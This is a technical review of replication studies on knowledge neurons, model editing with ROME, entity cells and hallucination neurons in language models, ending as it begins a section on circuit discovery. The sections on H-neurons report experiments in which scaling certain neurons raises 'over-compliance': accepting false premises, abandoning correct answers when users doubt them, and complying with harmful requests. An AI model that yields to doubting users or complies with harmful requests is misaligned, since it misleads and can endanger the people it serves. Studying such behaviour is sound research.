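Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29.03%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%, and the right answer could still be the model's top answer. When Dai and colleagues zeroed neurons chosen only for their high activations, the probability fell by only 1.47%, so disturbing strongly active neurons isn't enough to produce the effect.

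However, the suppression test is close to circular. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral above equals $P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$, which is the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero. The search picks the neurons whose removal lowers the answer's probability most, and the test removes them. Unless the neurons' effects cancel, some drop is guaranteed. The size of the drop is still informative, since it shows that about four neurons in 36,864 can noticeably lower that probability.

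Other results in the paper don't have this problem. On text from the web, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 when a passage contained both halves of the fact, 0.019 when it contained only the first, and −0.018 on random passages. Two facts shared an average of 0.09 neurons if their relations were different and 1.23, or about 30% of a typical set, if their relations were the same. Some of the neurons may therefore represent a relation, such as "capital of", more than any one fact.

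Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output vectors and adding a multiple of the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. They called this a proof of concept and left precise editing to later work.

### From neurons to whole MLP blocks

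*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) made a related claim about larger parts of the model. The researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs. The clean run processes a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the prediction wrong. The third run also adds the noise, but restores one internal state, at one token and layer, to its value from the clean run. The researchers then measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

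Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At this "early site", restoring the MLP blocks' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at a "late site", on the last token of the prompt in the final layers. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

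This conflicts with Dai and colleagues' finding that most knowledge neurons are in BERT's top layers. Part of the reason may be that they scored neurons only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, so they could not have found an early site at the subject's name.

To test their account, Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact in a single MLP block. When the model reads the last token of a subject's name, the activations of the block's neurons form a vector $\mathbf{k}_*$. The block's output is $W\mathbf{k}_*$, where the columns of the matrix $W$ are the neurons' output vectors. ROME first searches for an output $\mathbf{v}_*$ that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes $W$ so that $\mathbf{k}_*$ produces $\mathbf{v}_*$:

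$$\hat W = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}\mathbf{k}_*}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\mathbf{k}_*$ confirms that the new output is $\mathbf{v}_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which activations tend to occur together, and including it limits how much the edit disturbs other stored associations. The update shifts the output vectors of all the block's neurons along one direction, by different amounts, so a successful ROME edit supports a claim about the whole component rather than about four neurons.

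The edits were very successful by the usual measures. Meng and colleagues tried to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL. Before editing, the model already preferred the false answer in 22.2% of cases. After ROME it did so in essentially all of them, and in 96.4% of cases with reworded prompts, with little effect on similar subjects. They also tried Dai and colleagues' editing method, which raised the 22.2% only to 28.7%. So on a different model and harder facts, editing through knowledge neurons nearly failed. (The success of ROME in the layers that tracing had picked out seemed to confirm the tracing, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questioned that link.)

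### The same search finds neurons for grammar

If the search finds neurons that store facts, it shouldn't work equally well on something that isn't a fact. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran the search in BERT, with the same formula and thresholds, on the agreement between a noun and the word before it, as in "Carl cures those horses" rather than "that horses".

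The search selected the same layer 9 neuron for every noun phrase with "these" or "those". It selected one layer 10 neuron for 93% of phrases with "this" and 75% of phrases with "that". It selected neither neuron for phrases of the opposite number. Zeroing the layer 9 neuron made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely, including words like "both", "several" and "every" that were not used in the search. This is a clean localization by the original paper's standards.

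Zeroing the plural neuron also made the word "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it usually appears with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than grammar. They think that the neurons found for facts do the same, and suggest that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

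This is plausible because the search ranks neurons by their effect on the probability of one word in one blank, so it can't distinguish a fact from a common word combination. Finding a neuron for plurals shows that passing the search is not evidence of storing a fact, but it doesn't rule out a neuron dedicated to Dublin.

Niu and colleagues' second objection is that the effect is small. Suppressing the neurons shifted the probabilities but rarely changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong forms. In the test where suppression did the most damage, it overturned 5.2% of predictions, lowering accuracy from 100% to 94.8%. In three similar tests, it overturned between 2.0% and 2.7%. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation of knowledge-neuron edits in T5-XL and GPT-J on two datasets. The share of edits that produced the intended answer ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%.

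They also re-examined causal tracing. The division between an early MLP site and a late attention site disappeared on grammatical prompts, and it was also missing from many individual facts and from their averages. The two-site picture may therefore describe the facts that Meng and colleagues averaged over better than it describes factual recall in general.

ROME's edits could also fail on related prompts, even though between 96% and 100% of them produced the intended answer on the original prompt in Niu and colleagues' tests. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and that Rome is the capital of Italy. After another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

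Meng and colleagues had already written that a fact and its reverse need two separate edits, so the failure with reversed sentences was expected. The synonym failure also follows from the method, because ROME attaches the new answer to the activations that a particular name produces, and a synonym produces different ones. Neither failure therefore refutes the claim that middle MLP blocks help to recall an answer when the model processes a subject's name. But both count against calling the stored item a fact, because someone who believed that Rome was Canada's capital would accept the sentence in either order.

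### Rewording the question

The second threshold in the original search assumes that different wordings of a fact rely on the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption by running the search separately for each wording. If $\mathcal N_1, \dots, \mathcal N_k$ are the sets found for a fact's $k$ wordings, its consistency score is

$$CS = \frac{\big|\{n : n \text{ is in at least two of the } \mathcal N_i\}\big|}{|\mathcal N_1 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal N_k|}.$$

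This score is more lenient than a Jaccard index, which counts only neurons that appear in every set. If three wordings give the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {D}, only B of the four neurons appears in more than one set, so the score is 1/4.

Chen and colleagues used ParaRel facts, three models and three search methods, including the one from Dai and colleagues. They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed cutoff. They then erased the neurons found for one wording of a fact and tested the model on that wording and the others.

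| | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent facts, Dai and colleagues' search | 44% | 60% | 84% |
| Inconsistent facts by all three searches | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Average score of the consistent facts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Inconsistent facts: erasure success, same wording | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Inconsistent facts: erasure success, other wordings | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
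| Consistent facts: erasure success, same wording | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Consistent facts: erasure success, other wordings | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The percentages in the first two rows, including the 77% for LLaMA3, depend on the cutoff. The paper also reports a highly significant difference between the two groups' scores, but this means little because the researchers used those same scores to divide the facts. The third row is more informative, showing that even among the "consistent" facts, about four fifths of the neurons found with any wording were found with only one.

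The evidence includes erasure results as well as overlap scores. For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings. When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons for all the wordings together, success rose to between 0.40 and 0.60, but this badly damaged the models. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled in LLaMA3-8B and tripled in GPT-2.

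As a replacement, they propose "query localization", in which the neurons belong to the query and attention selects which of them become active. As evidence, they report that weakening the strongest attention scores lowered the activation of the neurons for the current wording but hardly changed it for those tied to other wordings. The bottom two rows of the table suggest that the original claim partly holds for facts with more consistent neurons, which were a majority in GPT-2 but a minority in the two LLaMA models. For these facts, erasure worked about as well on new wordings as on the old one.

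*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) reports more favorable results for knowledge neurons. The study used questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" The researchers used several simple questions to locate the neurons for each fact, then zeroed or amplified those neurons while the model answered the combined question. Zeroing the neurons for both facts made 77% of the correct answers wrong in Mistral-7B, 64% in LLaMA2-7B and 92% in LLaMA3-8B. Zeroing the same number of random neurons made 9%, 26% and 4% wrong. Amplifying the located neurons corrected about a third of the wrong answers.

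So neurons found with one kind of question had large effects on another kind, which is a success under changed prompts. This result is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' result for LLaMA3-8B, but differences in how the studies searched for neurons may explain part of the gap. The two-fact study kept any neuron shared by more than 20% of the wordings, a much lower threshold than the original 70%, and found 22 to 28 neurons per fact. These sets resemble Chen and colleagues' pooled sets, which also carried over to new wordings but harmed the model in general. The random control doesn't rule out similar harm here, which would take a test on unrelated questions with control neurons of similar activation.

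### A rerun in GPT-2's last layer

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) offers the most radical reinterpretation. Balogh applied the attribution method to 20 factual prompts in GPT-2 Small, looking only at the last of its 12 MLP blocks, and listed the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt. Eight neurons each appeared in 16 to 19 of the 20 lists. If neurons store particular facts, prompts about Paris and Jupiter should give different lists.

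Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It rose on 17 prompts, barely changed on two and fell on one. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the prediction toward common words like "the" and "in", regardless of the topic. By the last layer, attention has already brought the fact into the residual stream, and removing the neurons lets it reach the output. Balogh therefore calls them routing neurons, meaning that they steer the prediction without storing the fact.

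The rise in probability is odd because a high positive score means that zeroing the neuron alone lowers the answer's probability. If zeroing 20 top-ranked neurons together raises it, either the neurons must interact strongly or the ranking must have included neurons with large negative scores. In the second case, the test would have removed neurons that the original method would not have called knowledge neurons.

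Balogh's evidence is also narrow. It covers 20 prompts and one layer of a small model, and the zeroing experiment had no random sets of neurons for comparison. BERT reads text in both directions and GPT-2 only from left to right, and Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons are also routing neurons. Dai and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt that they are. A neuron that ranks highly on every prompt would pass both of their thresholds, so facts with different relations would often share it, but in BERT such facts shared almost no knowledge neurons.

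Balogh extends the argument to ROME, suggesting that its edits change routing rather than stored facts. But ROME edits middle layers, and Balogh reports that the routing structure appears only in the final layer. Balogh also accepts earlier evidence that MLP blocks in middle layers promote correct answers. The rerun is a good reason to distrust attribution scores in the final layer of GPT-2 Small, but it gives little evidence about the middle layers that ROME edits.

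Another replication involved applying the attribution method to a new task, dense retrieval, in which a search system turns queries and documents into vectors and compares them. In 2024, Reichman and Heck used the method to argue that fine-tuning BERT for search spreads its knowledge over more neurons. Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025), in *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, tried to reproduce this without the original code and had to guess which output the attribution scores referred to.

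Yao and colleagues found the same pattern on two datasets in the query encoder of DPR, the retriever from the original study. After fine-tuning, more neurons passed the threshold in the first half of each MLP block, which holds the keys, and fewer did in the second half of the early blocks. DPR's document encoder showed only the increase. In Contriever, which builds its vectors differently, and RepLlama, which is based on Llama instead of BERT, fine-tuning reduced the number of neurons in the first half. The pattern therefore held across datasets but didn't extend to the other models. Yao and colleagues add that the attribution method may be unreliable for dense retrieval.

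### One neuron per entity

The strongest recent case for localized factual recall changes what the neuron is supposed to represent. Dai and colleagues kept the fact constant and varied the wording. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, kept the entity constant and varied the attribute, with prompts like "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to a person, place or thing whatever the question about it. For each neuron, they standardized its activation against 399 general prompts, giving a value $z$, and computed

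$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

over the prompts about one entity. The neuron with the highest score is both strongly and steadily active.

Some neuron always ranks first, so this step produces a candidate for each of the study's 200 popular entities. The evidence comes from two further tests. In the first, the researchers multiplied the candidate's activation by a negative number and checked whether the model lost facts about that entity without breaking down. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 in Qwen2.5-7B reduced a measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates in this model, 131 passed.

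In the second test, the researchers replaced the entity's name with "X", set the model's internal state there to the average for all entities, and activated the candidate neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name. With the right neuron active, a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% with a different entity's neuron or only the average state. Few localization studies test so directly whether one neuron can restore knowledge, or include a control that so clearly rules out a general effect of the intervention.

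Both tests have weaknesses. Multiplying by −3 removes the neuron's contribution but also adds a strong signal in the opposite direction, so the result doesn't show that the neuron is necessary. Showing that would require setting the neuron to zero or to its average. In the second test, the researchers chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result optimistic. The model also starts from a state that already represents an average entity, so the neuron doesn't have to create an entity representation from nothing.

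The evidence is mixed on whether the neurons represent entities or words. One neuron ranked first for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", and another ranked first for "Paris" in several scripts, which suggests that they represent entities. But the published list also has one neuron for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and one for both Troy and Helen of Troy. Since the search uses activations at the last token of the name, some neurons may respond partly to the final word.

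Yona and colleagues repeated the procedure in six other models. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 still passed the first test. Evidence from the newer Qwen3-8B was weaker. In other model families, most candidates failed:

| Model | Passed the suppression test, of 200 | Also passed an activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
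| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The activation test in this table compares probabilities and allows up to five neurons per entity, though in Qwen2.5-7B one was enough for 74 of the 75 entities. The share of entities with a neuron that passed both tests ranges from 2.5% in Llama and Mistral to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B. The high survival rate after instruction tuning is encouraging for anyone who wants to locate neurons before a model's final training, but it isn't replication in an independent model, because the tuned version starts from the same weights.

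### What is left of the original claim

The causal part of the knowledge neurons claim has held up best. In several models, changing a few to a few dozen neurons can change the probability of a factual answer far more than changing random neurons does. Balogh's experiment is an exception, but it covers one layer and may have used a different kind of ranking.

The claim that these neurons are tied to a fact however it is worded has held up for only some facts. It held up least well in LLaMA3-8B, the newest of the three models in Chen and colleagues' study. The two-fact experiments show that a larger set of neurons can carry over to new questions, but they don't show that such a set affects only one fact.

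The claim that the neurons *store* facts has the least support. The search works just as well on plurals as on facts, and edits through the neurons it finds usually fail. ROME edits succeed much more often, but they change a whole block's output vectors and do not carry over to the reversed sentence. In one model family, a single early neuron, called an entity cell, often gives access to the model's facts about an entity, but those facts may be spread over many later parts of the model.

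None of the failures comes from repeating the suppression test on facts in BERT, the model the claim was first made about, so the original measurements may be reproducible. The interpretation failed to carry over, as did the expectation that a few neurons found with one set of prompts would control a fact in other models and sentences.

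## Did hallucination neurons hold up?

Hallucination neurons were proposed more recently than knowledge neurons, and other researchers began re-testing the claim within months. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it is inventing the answer to a factual question, and that the same neurons make the model too willing to go along with the user. The most direct replication, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that a handful of neurons can predict wrong answers, but found that the search often picks different neurons when the data change. The claim that these neurons cause the model to go along with the user has been tested much less.

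### The original study

Gao and colleagues asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times per question. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly every time. Refusals didn't count as incorrect, so the second group contains only confident errors. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that contained the answer.

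Next, they measured how much each neuron contributed to its MLP block's output. If $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $\mathbf{v}_i$ its output vector and $\mathbf{y}$ the output of the whole block, the score, called CETT, is

$$c_i = \frac{|a_i|\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert}.$$

They averaged this score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained a sparse probe to give a high output for the answer tokens of wrong responses and a low output for everything else. Training minimised the prediction error plus $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$, where $w_i$ is the weight on neuron $i$. The added term, an L1 penalty, makes the probe sparse. The neurons left with positive weights are the hallucination neurons, or H-neurons.

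The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, determines how many neurons remain. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the H-neurons suppressed. The size of the set therefore depends partly on this rule, which favours neurons that can be suppressed without lowering the model's score.

For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the accuracy of both classifiers, with the second one's in brackets. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions. The last column uses questions about things that don't exist.

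| Model | H-neurons per million | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 350 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 180 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
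| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The H-neurons did better than the random neurons in every case but one. In Llama-3.1-8B, they detected invented entities with only 43.1% accuracy, which is also worse than guessing. The paper nevertheless describes the results as consistent across all scenarios. The random neurons usually beat 50%, so some of the signal must be spread widely through the model.

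Gao and colleagues tested whether the H-neurons play a causal role by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured four kinds of "over-compliance": answering questions with false premises, accepting false information in the prompt, abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it, and complying with harmful requests. They didn't measure whether the models invented fewer facts. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady, and in Gemma-3-4B the tendency to give in to a doubting user first rose and then fell.

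The paper reports no scaling experiment with random neurons, so these results alone can't show that the effect is specific to H-neurons. One of the four measures, the rate of compliance with false information in the prompt, is also questionable. It is the score on the FaithEval benchmark, which counts an answer as correct if it follows the supplied text, so a higher score could mean that the model is better at following instructions.

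### Predicting wrong answers

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, one of the original six models, and in MedGemma 4B, a version of it trained further on medical data. They trained separate probes on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

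The probes used two to nine neurons and reached 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open in Gemma, and slightly less in MedGemma. Detection replicated, though only weakly on NQ-Open. The paper also reports that its results exceed the original ones, but it compares different quantities. Its "gap" is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gap is the difference in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons. The paper also attributes the original gaps to "a different model family", but they match the original figures for Gemma-3-4B.

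A fairer comparison uses the probe trained on TriviaQA, as in the original study. Its balanced accuracy was 71% on TriviaQA (77% in the original), 78% on BioASQ (71%) and 65% on NQ-Open (71%). Performance was broadly similar, but the two studies defined hallucination differently. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, so a question the model declined to answer ten times would be labelled a hallucination.

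Another replication in Gemma 3 4B came closer to the original result. According to *Current results*, a project page from spring 2026, a probe with 38 neurons reached 76.5% accuracy on 780 questions not in its training data. The original figure for the model was 76.9%.

Results were worse when the type of task changed. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained probes on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes' average AUROC was 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that different areas of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons.

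But their tasks also differ in format. TriviaQA answers are free text, the legal and science tests are multiple choice, and the tests of financial sentiment, moral judgement and code security are classification tasks with two or three classes. If a model's mistakes on a yes-or-no test are mostly wrong "yes" answers, a probe can succeed by detecting "yes", and it will then fail elsewhere. This might explain why some probes did much worse than chance on a new task, with an AUROC as low as 0.21. Probes transferred best between law and science, the only two multiple-choice tests. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured reasoning, but the shared format is a simpler explanation. Between the open-ended datasets that Cavus and colleagues used, transfer AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.87.

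Good detection does not require special neurons either. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B, using activations from the best layer at the end of the prompt. Selected neurons clearly beat random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50. With 500 random neurons, AUROC was 0.76 to 0.86, almost the same as each model's best result. An L1 probe that selected its own set kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons in a single layer, so sparsity depends heavily on the set-up.

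Their experiment probably overstates how widely the signal is spread, because it pooled four datasets with very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA, for example, was wrong on 75% of the questions from one medical exam but only 7% of a set of automatically generated questions. A probe could score well just by recognising which dataset a question came from, and random neurons would be enough for that. PMC-LLaMA's AUROC was 0.77 on the pooled data but only about 0.6 within the two exam datasets, which supplied most of the questions.

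The evidence supports the claim that a small set of selected neurons predicts wrong answers better than a random set of the same size, at least for short factual questions. That isn't enough to treat a probe trained on TriviaQA as a general hallucination detector.

### Why the probe picks different neurons

An L1 penalty gives unstable results when neurons are correlated. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have the same score on every response, and the probe predicts best when their weights add up to 2. The penalty is proportional to $|w_1| + |w_2|$, so it is the same whether all the weight is on neuron 1, all of it is on neuron 2, or half is on each.

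Now suppose that neuron 2's scores are 1% higher in the sample. The same predictions require

$$w_1 + 1.01\,w_2 = 2.$$

The optimal solution is $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 \approx 1.98$, which drops neuron 1 from the set. If neuron 1's scores are 1% higher in the next sample, the solution keeps neuron 1 and drops neuron 2 instead. A researcher would report a different hallucination neuron each time, though the two are equally informative.

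A dense probe with an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, doesn't have this problem. Its solution is $w_1 \approx 0.99$ and $w_2 \approx 1.00$, and a 1% change in the scores hardly affects it. But the probe gives nearly every neuron some weight, so it doesn't produce a short list of neurons.

Cavus and colleagues designed five diagnostics to check for this and other weaknesses, and propose them as a minimum standard for any claim that a sparse set of neurons localizes a behaviour. The table shows their results for Gemma, with the first three rows in the order TriviaQA, BioASQ, NQ-Open.

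| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of selected neurons with neurons outside the set | Above 0.7 for more than about 30% of the set | 7 of 10, 8 of 8, 4 of 4 |
| Overlap between sets from five bootstrap resamples | Mean Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| Overlap with the top neurons of a dense probe | Below 50% | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Suppression compared with random neurons from the same layers | No numerical threshold | Accuracy of 47.2% with H-neurons suppressed, 48.2% with random ones |
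| Overlap between datasets or models | Mean Jaccard index at or near zero | 0.29, 0.08 and 0 between pairs of datasets |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close correlate outside the set, as expected if the probe had selected one neuron from each of several correlated groups. But Cavus and colleagues don't report how often a randomly chosen neuron has such a correlate. If nearly all neurons do, the result describes the whole model more than H-neurons in particular.

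The disagreement between sparse and dense probes has the same explanation. If 50 similar neurons share a weight in the dense probe, each gets about a fiftieth of it and ranks below an unrelated neuron with a moderate weight. A low overlap therefore shows that the ranking is unreliable, but the selected neurons may still be informative. The bootstrap results are less damaging than they look, because for sets of equal size, two resamples shared roughly 60% to 80% of their neurons. Cavus and colleagues also describe their thresholds as empirical guidelines.

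Other studies found similar instability. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their probes with different random seeds, the selected sets of neurons had a mean Jaccard index of 0.467. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons separately by CETT and by a simpler measure of activation. Detection was almost equally good with either ranking, but the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons.

The replications in Gemma 3 4B also found different numbers of H-neurons. The original study's ratio implies about 35, the project page lists 38, and Cavus and colleagues found 9 in one TriviaQA run and 10 in another. In the set of 38, neuron 4288 in layer 20 had by far the largest weight, 1.65 times the next largest, but it was not especially important. According to the project's *Anchor 1 appendix*, it fell to fifth place under a weaker penalty, and its AUROC on its own was only 0.59. *Detection Is Not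 Enough*, another of the project's pages, reports that the weaker penalty increased the set to 219 neurons and raised accuracy from 76.5% to 80.5%.

No neuron appeared in Gemma's sets for all three datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Cavus and colleagues call the first two overlaps significant, but small random sets drawn from 348,160 neurons almost never overlap, so even one shared neuron gives a tiny p-value. Two searches using the same method on the same model could easily share a few neurons unrelated to hallucination, such as neurons that are active whenever the model gives a short answer. A more informative control would be a set of neurons selected for an unrelated property, such as whether the answer is a person's name.

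Three neurons were in both Gemma's TriviaQA set and MedGemma's BioASQ set. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also in Gemma's BioASQ set, and Cavus and colleagues suggest targeting it in future experiments. But MedGemma started from Gemma's weights, so the shared neurons are weak evidence that other models have similar ones.

### Suppressing the neurons

Cavus and colleagues also report confirming the original causal claim. When they suppressed Gemma's nine TriviaQA neurons, accuracy on 500 held-out questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, using five random seeds. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, which is more than half of the original drop. The difference of one percentage point between the two conditions amounts to five questions.

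Cavus and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between suppression and the untouched model, not between suppression and the control. It comes from McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. In MedGemma, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ by 0.9 points, while the random control scored 1.8 points above the untouched model. If random neurons can change accuracy by twice as much, a 0.9-point drop is weak evidence of an effect specific to H-neurons.

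The effect was also in an unexpected direction. If these neurons cause false answers, one might expect suppressing them to make the model more accurate, or at least more willing to admit that it doesn't know. The scoring method couldn't detect more admissions of ignorance, because it counted refusals as incorrect. The sets used by Cavus and colleagues may also have included neurons that contribute more to correct answers. Those neurons have negative weights, and Cavus and colleagues included every neuron with a non-zero weight, while Gao and colleagues scaled only those with positive weights.

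More importantly, this experiment measured accuracy, not over-compliance, so it didn't repeat the test behind the original causal claim. The original penalty setting also favoured neurons that could be suppressed while preserving accuracy, whereas the replication used a fixed penalty. A small drop in accuracy in the replication therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the original result.

Other attempts to reduce errors by changing selected neurons mostly failed. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers on the task used to find them by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Vankadaru and colleagues compared steering selected neurons with controls in 16 model-dataset combinations and found no significant advantage in any. Some of those tests included few wrong answers,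 and all changed a single layer, so they don't rule out that a broader intervention would work.

The most favourable result comes from a study of invented references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that predict errors in each part of a citation, such as the title or the author list. To make the selection more stable, they combined L1 and L2 penalties, repeated the search on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of the runs. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met this threshold. Suppressing the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76% to 83%, and suppressing the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 18% to 24%.

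Each of these gains amounts to roughly six citations out of about 100 per condition. Suppressing the neurons for years or venues lowered accuracy on those fields. Suppressing the selected neurons gave higher scores than suppressing random ones in four of five fields (p = 0.062), though partly because the random ablations did so much damage. They reduced the share of correct titles to 60%, a surprisingly large loss from removing at most a few hundred of 1.8 million neurons. The stable selection method improves on a single L1 probe, but the causal result needs a larger test, ideally in a second model.

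### The over-compliance claim

*Current results* repeated the over-compliance tests in Gemma 3 4B and added random controls. In the false-information test, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge if the supplied text conflicted with established facts, so following the text was a real failure, unlike in the original benchmark. Compliance on that test rose by 2.09 percentage points per unit of scaling, compared with 0.02 points for random sets of 38 neurons. On questions with false premises, it rose by 1.62 points per unit. *Progress*, an earlier report from the project, reports eight random sets for the first test and three for the second.

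This is the best evidence that the original causal result is more than a side effect of disturbing the model, though it covers only one model. A comparison with random neurons whose contributions are of similar size would still be a stricter control.

The effect was also limited to a minority of questions, as 862 of the 1,000 questions with false information had the same outcome at every scaling factor. With the benchmark's usual prompt, compliance seemed to fall as scaling increased, because the model began writing out its answer instead of giving a letter, and the automatic scoring couldn't process it. The number of these unscored answers rose from 9 to 150, so the neurons affect the form of an answer as well as its content. Correcting for the unscored answers raised the measured compliance rate at the highest factor from 63.6% to 72.1%.

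It is still uncertain whether the causal claim replicates for harmful requests, because the result depends on how the responses are scored. The original study cut responses off after 256 tokens. In March 2026, the project repeated the experiment with responses of up to 5,000 tokens and concluded that the original increase was an artifact of the cutoff. In April, it scored responses to a set of 500 prompts with two versions of its automated evaluator. Harmful responses rose by 2.30 points per unit of scaling under one version and by 0.46 points under the other, where the confidence interval included zero. The second version's scores did, however, show responses becoming more harmful in substance.

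## Does the located set change when the prompts change?

Searches for hallucination neurons often picked different neurons when the data changed, and searches for knowledge neurons did so when the wording changed. Weaknesses in those searches might explain both results. To test whether the problem is more general, researchers use simple artificial tasks, where they can generate thousands of prompts and control exactly how the prompts differ. Most of this work is about circuits, which can consist of components, neurons or the connections between them.

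### The circuit for indirect objects

The best-known of these tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), which *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls the most replicated task in circuit discovery research. The model reads a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down, John passed the salt to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. GPT-2 Small gets about 80% of these sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

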